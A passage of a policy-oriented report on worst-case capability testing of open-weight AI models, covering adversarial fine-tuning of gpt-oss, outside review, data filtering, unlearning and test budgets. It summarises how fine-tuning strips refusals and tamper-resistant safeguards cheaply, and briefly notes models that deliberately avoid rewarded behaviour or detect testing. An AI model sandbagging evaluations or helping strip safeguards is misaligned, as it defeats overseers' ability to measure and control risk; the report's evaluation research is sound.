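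The biology result is therefore mainly evidence that testing only the original model would have missed ability it already had or could gain from a browser. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model new dangerous skills. The hacking result is a more direct test of that, and it showed almost no new skill from fine-tuning, at least for this model and this training.

The hacking result could mean that gpt-oss was already near the limit of what fine-tuning could achieve, or that the 264 training puzzles were too few and too narrow. The training set had many cryptography problems but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The first explanation would reassure an authority, while the second would mean that a better-prepared attacker could do more. The failure of the other methods slightly favours the first, but those methods relied on similar puzzles and equally simple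 tools.

### How much the result supports

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues caution, however, that their tests may have fallen short of the model's true worst case, and they give several reasons why.

OpenAI's training data for these tests was small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Its tools were basic, and other researchers have had better results in hacking by letting one model divide the work among several others. OpenAI also did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out, although it acknowledges that this could increase capability more than reinforcement learning did. A well-prepared attacker could improve on all of this, so the scores are lower bounds on worst-case capability. OpenAI's model card acknowledges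 that this is probably true of the hacking scores.

The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models either, because it lacked the capacity to do so for every model. This does not affect the test of whether gpt-oss could reach High, but it makes gpt-oss seem to add more to existing models than it does, since an attacker could fine-tune the rivals too. The finding that gpt-oss added little is therefore better supported than the finding that it stayed below High. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm from release as limited.

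Even if each release in a series is correctly found to add little risk, the series could still reach a dangerous level, as OpenAI's researchers point out. They recommend considering a model's absolute capability as well as what it adds. How an approval rule should combine the two is a separate question.

OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case tests on its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* argues that the earlier work still applies because the new models were trained without additional biology or cybersecurity data.

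There is a sound argument behind this. Let M be the original model, M′ the new version, and c the cost of turning M into M′. Then

C*(M′,B) ≤ C*(M,B + c)

because anyone who could make M′ dangerous for B could have started from M, paid c to make M′, and then done the same. If c is small compared with B, the new version adds little to the worst case. But this inequality is about true worst-case capability, and OpenAI only had a lower bound for M. If the original test missed something, the extension to M′ misses it too.

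### What the outside reviewers examined

Before fine-tuning gpt-oss for the published study, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's team. OpenAI took their advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

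METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI required each recommendation to improve either the fine-tuning or the tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is enough time to add a data set or rerun a test, but probably too short for a trial of whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model. Such a trial would be closer to the definition of High.

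Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Much therefore depended on this test, and METR wanted OpenAI to check it. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. The exercises in finding protocol errors also came from this review. Without them, the model might have scored low on ProtocolQA only because nobody had trained it for the task.

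Another reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test measured something the others did not. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have been above the expert baseline on every test in the original set, which would have made it harder to use as an example of a model below High. o3 later fell short on a second test, the new TroubleshootingBench.

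#### Unpublished thresholds

METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it judges this through "a holistic process" that considers test results, likely attackers, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had pre-registered them.

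Whether a model reaches expert level can depend on the baseline. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' most common answers, which scored 80%. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's conclusion without knowing which baseline it used and how many tests a model must pass to count as High.

This is a bigger problem for government approval than it was for OpenAI's own release. A company can reasonably use judgement in deciding what to release, but a condition for more computing power will not constrain a developer much if it can choose the baseline after seeing the scores. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, it suggests that they share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

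#### How much advice OpenAI took

METR writes that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly met. METR counts the other five urgent recommendations as implemented.

The model card gives only combined figures for the reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. The three urgent ones it turned down were not among METR's six, so they must have come from SecureBio or Kang. OpenAI rejected the proposal to drop ProtocolQA. It also declined to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. Finally, it declined to test how far an open-weight model could help an attacker by answering the questions that a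 closed-weight model refuses.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison, relevant to the missing criteria, between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

#### What OpenAI did not ask

METR's review is evidence that the fine-tuning and testing were reasonably well designed, but METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. On the thresholds, OpenAI asked METR to judge only whether the reasons were clearly explained, not whether they were good.

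OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. An attacker could download those weights and train them further, so the danger would depend on what both had spent, which could be far more than the test's seven-figure budget.

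## Can hazardous skills be removed so that fine-tuning does not bring them back?

No published method of removing hazardous knowledge from a model has reliably stopped someone with the weights and suitable data from restoring it. A developer that has removed such knowledge therefore can't assume that an adversarial fine-tuning test would bring out nothing dangerous. The best results come from leaving hazardous text out of the original training. Models trained this way have withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. Even so, in the fairly small models that researchers have tested, undoing the filtering takes less than $100 of computing time.

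### Recovery curves

Since a hidden skill usually comes back with much less fine-tuning than a missing one, testers can check a claim of removal with a recovery curve, which plots the model's score on a hazardous skill against the amount of fine-tuning. They measure that amount in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples, or in tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Let S(t) be the score after t steps, and let R be the score of a reference model that never had the safeguard. The share of the lost skill that has come back is

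r(t) = (S(t) − S(0)) / (R − S(0))

Suppose models X and Y would each score 70 without a safeguard and 30 with one. Model X reaches 60 after 100 fine-tuning steps, regaining 30 of the 40 lost points, so r(100) = 75%. Model Y needs 8,000 steps to reach 60. Y's safeguard therefore has far more tamper resistance, which is the effort it takes to undo a model's built-in safeguards by changing its weights.

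An authority would care less about the share recovered than about the score itself. If its limit is 55, both models eventually exceed it, so the authority would need to know whether the fine-tuning needed to exceed it costs more than the assumed attacker can spend. A recovery curve can disprove a claim of removal but can't prove one, because a different fine-tuning recipe might raise the score faster.

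The best reference model is one trained in the same way on the same data, except for the removal. For a frontier model, that means paying for much of the training twice.

### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

Dombrowski and colleagues undid refusal training with a few dozen examples, which suggests that fine-tuning reverses it almost at once.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Che and colleagues restored much of the supposedly erased biology knowledge with a single fine-tuning step on harmless text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer had consistently undone existing techniques, including those designed to resist tampering. They suggest that these techniques rarely change a model's internal representations deeply enough to prevent recovery.

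Filtering removes hazardous documents from the data before training, so the model never learns from them. OpenAI did this partially for gpt-oss by halving some of the biology data.

| Safeguard | When the developer applies it | Fine-tuning that undid it in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After the main training | A few dozen examples |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | After the main training | Often between one step and several hundred |
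| Filtering hazardous text | Before the main training | Up to about 10,000 steps |

A developer whose model fails the approval test can add refusal training or unlearning to the finished model. To filter the training data instead, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch, and under a limit on compute, that training run might itself need permission.

### Why tamper-resistant training failed longer tests

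Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model resist later attacks on its weights. The best-known method, Tamper Attack Resistance, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, called it the first to hold up under the tests its developers considered.

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the evaluations of this method and of representation noising, which tries to turn a model's internal response to harmful text into random noise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the random seed, the training software, the schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A defence that fails under a different random seed was never strong, because changing the seed doesn't make an attacker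 more capable.

Zloczower and colleagues then tried the simplest way to strengthen the attack, which is to train for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences and found two broad strategies. Some defences try to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. Others let it progress but try to make the model's general ability collapse as it does, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. All fifteen are designed around a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The defender has to set those limits before release, and the attacker can then train past them.

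The team applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights), each time making three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. That made 72 runs, plus matching runs on undefended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's general ability and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (no use to the person asking) to 1.

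In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.37 on average. The defenses failed most clearly on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

Some defences failed less than others, and the smallest increase in harmfulness was only 0.022. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on general ability, against 0.664 for the undefended model. With the same defence on another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have gained a more compliant model that was of little use.

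These results are better evidence about refusals than about knowledge, because the score measures how useful a model's answers to harmful requests are, across many kinds of harm. Most of the six defences also aim to keep a model refusing. The team ran each combination only once, and they don't know whether the defence that held on Zephyr would have survived training beyond their longest attack.

Zloczower and colleagues double the length of the attack and check whether it succeeds more often, a method they borrow from older research on attacks against machine-learning systems. If the model is still regaining the hazardous skill when the test ends, the testers stopped too early to know how much of it fine-tuning can restore.

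### Filtering text about dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute that training did.

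O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and Che also used. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge did not measurably drop.

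The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The text came from the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the blocklist, so it closely matched what the filter had removed, which favoured the attacker. The filtered models still resisted better than models protected by circuit breaking, which is listed as representation rerouting in Che and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous subject.

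The filtered models did worse than models with circuit breaking against one kind of tampering, which disturbs a model's activations while it answers. That attack worked only when the model was given all the answer options, and the team suspects it mostly taught the model to guess well.

#### How much resistance is that?

In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, noting that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms because anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

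A later study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and partners, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), treats the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the lost knowledge. It estimates that one such run takes about ten hours on an Nvidia H200 chip and costs about $50. Filtering can therefore resist fine-tuning ten times better than the alternatives and still be cheap to undo.

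O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle. They note that the WMDP documents and test questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make. Assembling dangerous material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, who may be hard to find. Nobody knows how much this effort affects the result of fine-tuning. An attacker like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could afford either sum.

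#### When the missing information is in the prompt

Even without fine-tuning, a filtered model can use facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks the team tried separately. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

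O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract, but less reassuring for a model that searches the web by itself and combines what it finds in many papers. Web browsing was one of the main reasons the biology version of gpt-oss improved. A test of a filtered model should therefore include search tools and relevant documents, or it will miss some of what an attacker could do.

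The gap can be useful when the weights are closed. A developer could train a filtered model and give only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material.

#### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering training data seems to work for specialist facts but not for bad behaviour in general. Other teams that filtered out toxic or broadly harmful text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from one of those projects, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

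Their explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A willingness to be rude or to go along with a harmful request requires no particular facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text. If they are right, a developer can plausibly claim to have filtered out virology but not willingness to help with an attack.

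The experiments covered only one size of model, and all the models were less capable than the best of that size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues studied how filtering changes with scale in protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins rather than from human text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins, but someone could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release them with open weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard.

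The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

The filter mainly limited what the models learned about viral proteins. Unfiltered models predicted the effects of mutations better as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained with all viral proteins removed, but with their non-viral relatives kept, achieved 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins and only 36% for viral ones, though the uncertainty on the lower figure is wide (13% to 60%). The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size because the unfiltered models learned more and more from the viral data.

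However, the effect was uneven across viruses. In the largest models, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the loss in sequence prediction among the families with enough test data. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. Mutation prediction barely changed for the family that includes influenza. An average score for "viral proteins" could lead an authority to think that the filter had suppressed skills it had hardly affected.

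Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance. The team counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size, and measured the compute this took in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The figures are ranges because the team scored the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Compute to recover sequence prediction (exaFLOPs) | Compute to recover mutation prediction (exaFLOPs) |
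|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The original training of that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Undoing the filter therefore took at most about 0.4% as much compute as training the model.

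A model with 20 times as many parameters needed at least 30 times as much compute to recover its sequence prediction. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it grew only in proportion to size, restoring a model 1,000 times larger than their biggest would cost up to $79,000, well within a seven-figure budget. Faster growth could push the cost beyond that budget, but nobody has trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at anything near that scale.

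Another of the team's experiments shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained 0.091 ahead. An authority assessing danger would care about the rise, while a researcher asking whether the filter still had an effect would look at the remaining gap.

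The result also qualifies the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing skill in filtered models. Harmless data may restore part of a skill if it is closely enough related to what the filter removed.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* likewise reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. It adds that a filtered model may already contain signs of hazardous ability that simple methods can read out.

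Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding suitable data, which is reasonable because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. They trained each model only once, and they measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. They also tried only one kind of attack and think cheaper ones may exist.

Their figures assume someone who knows how to fine-tune a model, and that skill is becoming more common. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models, and says that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them.

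### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported removing hazardous training data from a model near the frontier. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows main training. Both models have roughly 3 trillion parameters.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's account of the removal. The company noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced this to security material scattered through the general data used in the middle stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

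It then ran an in-house test in which a model had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%.

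Moonshot's comparison is valuable because it includes the twin model that a good recovery test needs. It also shows that the removal achieved little. The score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro without the removal, which reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Outside tests also found that K3.1 Pro is strong at hacking. It scored 64% on a cybersecurity skills index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 41% for K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's closed-weight model from June, on three new cyber ranges.

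Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). A model can meet that standard and still be better at hacking than any other model available for download, as long as some closed-weight model is better.

The removal probably achieved so little because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, find its faults and test a fix already has much of what it needs to attack the program. It is easier to separate viral proteins from other proteins, or facts about particular pathogens from the rest of biology. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on K3, so changes to the later stages of training would not have removed what K3 had already learned.

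Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning can restore what Moonshot removed. Moonshot could run one by fine-tuning the released model on security data and plotting any rise in its score from 81.0% towards the 90.5% that its twin reached. The result would matter to an authority whose limit lay between those two scores. With a limit of 60%, for example, the released model would fail without any fine-tuning.

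## What does a worst-case test cost, and how much effort is enough?

Removing the refusals of even a very large model can cost less than $500 in computing. Capability training on the scale that OpenAI assumed for an attacker would cost millions of dollars. That is about 1% of the cost of a frontier training run, but more than some smaller models cost to train. Nobody appears to have published the full cost of a worst-case test. How much effort is enough depends on which attacker the authority wants to guard against and whether the model's score was still rising when the testers stopped.

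### What the money pays for

Computing power is the easiest part of the cost to estimate. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, reports that teaching a raw model to follow instructions takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which is 270 to 1,400 times as much as its own harmful fine-tuning attacks. Each attack therefore took about two GPU-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00, so the computing power for one attack would cost $3 to $6.

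Testing a larger model costs only a little more. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 spent less than $500 on computing for the fine-tuning. About ten hours of work cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5%.

The cost of capability training is harder to estimate. It can be cheap when the goal is narrow and the data are public, as when Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing skills for under $80. It becomes expensive when testers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's performance on long, many-step tasks, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task before it can learn from them. Generating these attempts uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared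 with 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

Scoring the results also takes computing power. Zloczower and colleagues saved 2,016 versions of their models over 96 fine-tuning runs and gave each one 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 questions on general ability, which comes to more than three million answers. They don't report total GPU-hours because their records left out much of this work.

Expert-made data probably costs hundreds of thousands of dollars per field. The harmless WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. For its new troubleshooting test, OpenAI collected more than 100 laboratory protocols from scientists with doctorates and kept 52. Wallace and colleagues don't say what this cost, but if each protocol took ten hours at $150 an hour, 100 of them would cost $150,000, before paying the twelve scientists who supplied the human scores. OpenAI saved some money by having o3 generate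 practice exercises, but a model is unlikely to write good exercises about things it doesn't know.

Specialist staff may cost nearly as much as computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several frontier models. If staff made up the same share of a test's cost, a test with $5 million of computing would cost $7 million to $10 million in total.

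Delay could be the largest cost. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours, enough to run 5,000 chips for three weeks or 1,000 chips for three and a half months. OpenAI allowed only 14 business days for its reviewers' suggestions. A developer may also have idle chips while it waits for approval. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. If waiting left 5% of that compute idle for three weeks, the loss would be about $144 million, nearly 30 times the cost of the test's computing. Developers would try to avoid this by finding other work for the chips, or by starting the test on a near-final version of the model, as OpenAI did.

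There are no public figures for the cost of handling the resulting model securely. That cost would depend on whether the developer already has a well-guarded facility or has to build one.

### A seven-figure test beside a frontier training run

Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*). If a run costs $500 million and testers spend $5 million on computing, the middle of the seven-figure range, the test adds 1% to the cost. Separate $5 million tests for biology and hacking would together add 2%.

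The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to final training runs. They also give figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Computing cost to compare with | Amount | $5 million as a share |
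|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.1% |
| Assumed frontier training run | $500 million | 1% |
| Z.ai's research compute, one year | $216 million | 2.3% |
| MiniMax's research compute, one year | $141 million | 3.5% |
| MiniMax's final training runs | About $32 million | 16% |
| Z.ai's final training runs | About $27 million | 19% |
| Training run of the larger gpt-oss model, at $2 per GPU-hour | $4.2 million | 119% |

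The first steps after a halt might look more like the bottom of this table than the top. Denain and Wu convert computing into money as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak used × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million to $6 million under their assumptions. A $5 million test would then cost about as much as the training itself. An attacker with that much money could consider training a comparable model instead, if the halt did not prevent it. If each chip cost $2 an hour and ran at 10% of peak speed, a test would reach the draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $560,000.

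### Which attacker should the testers imitate?

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups by what they can do to an open-weight model, but don't attach sums of money to the groups. The last column below shows one way to turn the groups into tests.

| Attacker | Resources | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Existing software and published jailbreaks; does not change the weights | The model as built, plus any modified versions already in circulation |
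| Skilled developer | One machine and public fine-tuning tools | Refusal removal and small fine-tuning runs |
| Professional team | Engineers who can retrain the whole model and build tools around it | Capability training |
| Well-resourced actor | Expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's | The developer's best methods and specialist data |

Renting a machine with eight GPUs costs about $12,000 a month at $2 per GPU-hour, so even a skilled individual can afford to do more than remove a model's refusals. OpenAI's assumed attacker falls somewhere in the last two groups.

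For an open-weight model, the test budget should match the strongest group likely to share its work, rather than the typical attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. They expect the largest models to be harder to modify, because few people have the necessary hardware and skill, but it takes only one capable team to release a modified version.

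States are harder to plan for because some could outspend any test. A state that can build its own frontier model gains little from modifying someone else's, so the most useful upper limit for a test is the richest attacker that would still gain much from modifying the model. That could be a state without a frontier AI programme, or a group financed by one, with tens of millions of dollars to spend. Such an attacker might also have secret weapons data that civilian testers can't lawfully use, so only a government laboratory could run a realistic test.

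Developers have been vague about these choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one that ties testing effort to the resources "available to actors in threat models". It gives the policy 75% on this point and suggests the company could add specifics, such as the compute used for fine-tuning.

Testers could report the best score reached with budgets of $500, $50,000 and $5 million, rather than assuming a single attacker. A model that becomes dangerous for $500 poses a different problem from one that takes $5 million, even if both end with the same score.

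### Why a fixed sum goes out of date

The amount of computing a fixed dollar budget buys, and its share of the cost of a frontier training run, can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Although the periods differ, dividing the second rate by the first suggests that a dollar buys about 2.1 times as much computing each year. At that rate, $5 million would buy about nine times as much computing after three years as it does today. But if the cost of frontier runs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, $5 million would fall from 1% of the cost of a run to 0.07%.

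Falling computing prices help an attacker, but larger models cost more to fine-tune, roughly in proportion to their size. If computing becomes half as expensive while models grow tenfold, the same sum buys a fifth as many tokens of fine-tuning. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn the same skill, although Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models took disproportionately more computing to restore.

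During a halt, models would stop growing but chips and methods could continue to improve. The worst-case capability for a fixed sum would then rise every year, even for a model that nobody had touched. An authority can allow for this by testing with the budget that an attacker will have later:

test budget = B × gᵀ

Here B is the attacker's budget in dollars, g is the factor by which computing per dollar improves each year, and T is the number of years the result has to remain valid. With g = 2.1, guarding against an attacker who has $1 million to spend three years from now requires about $9 million of testing today. For open weights, T has no fixed limit because nobody can recall released weights.

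Chips are only part of the change. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of computing has ever fallen. The estimate is for running models rather than fine-tuning them, but reinforcement learning requires running the model a great deal. An attacker can also wait for a better model to start from. In October 2026, the best open-weight model scored as well on hacking as the best closed-weight model had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

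A budget would stay useful for longer if the authority stated it in FLOP, months, hours of expert work and types of data as well as in dollars, and revised it at least once a year. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. A large fall in the cost of fine-tuning should also trigger a retest, because attackers can then afford more fine-tuning even if the model hasn't changed.

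### When can the testers stop?

The best evidence is a plot of the score against the amount spent. In this invented example, a model can be approved only if its score stays below 60 against an attacker with $5 million to spend.

| Spent on fine-tuning | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | 46 | 46 |
| $1.2 million | 50 | 52 |
| $2.4 million | 54 | 54 |
| $4.8 million | 58 | 54 |

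Both models pass, but model A gains four points with every doubling of the budget and would reach 60 at about $6.8 million, so its result depends almost entirely on the budget the authority set. Model B's score has stopped rising, so an attacker with somewhat more money and the same methods would probably get no further.

The plot needs a common unit if testers use several methods. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure tampering in tokens, training steps, compute or effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute used by different prompt attacks in FLOP. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, and the total includes the compute used by any helper model and by the judge that scores the answers. Testers could measure fine-tuning in FLOP too.

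A plateau can be misleading, though, because the testers may have exhausted one set of training data when a better set would have raised the score again. The model may also be deliberately avoiding the behaviour that reinforcement learning would reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies this possibility in a simulation of OpenAI's biology training. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the model attempting the behaviour first.

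Testers can find out whether their methods work by trying them on a model that is known to have the skill. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a negative result means little without such a positive control. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure finds a dangerous skill in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in a model that doesn't. If the testers find nothing, the odds that the model has the skill change by a factor of

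(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Suppose the authority starts with even odds that the model has a hidden skill, and the test's false positive rate, q₀, is 5%. If the test detects a hidden skill 90% of the time (q₁ = 90%), a negative result lowers the probability of one from 50% to about 10%. If q₁ is 50%, the probability falls only to about 34%. But the control used to estimate q₁ has to resemble the model under test. If the new model can detect that it is being tested and the control can't, the estimate of q₁ will be too high.

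Having several teams run the test separately can show how much the result depends on who runs it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on certain long tasks, how testers drew out a model's ability mattered more than which version of the model they used. If each of three teams has an independent 50% chance of finding the best recipe, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. In practice the teams will have read the same papers, so the chance that all three miss it would be higher. They should keep their methods from one another at first, then combine the best ideas.

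Testers can't try every fine-tuning recipe, however many teams they use. Five learning rates, four training lengths, five data sets and three training methods make 300 combinations. Testing them all would cost about $24,000 at $79 a run, the most Maiwald and colleagues needed, but $300 million at $1 million a run. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and say researchers don't yet know which attacks are redundant. Testers can compare many recipes in short runs and spend most of the money on the best few, but they may discard one that starts slowly and would eventually have done best.

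### Dangers created by the test

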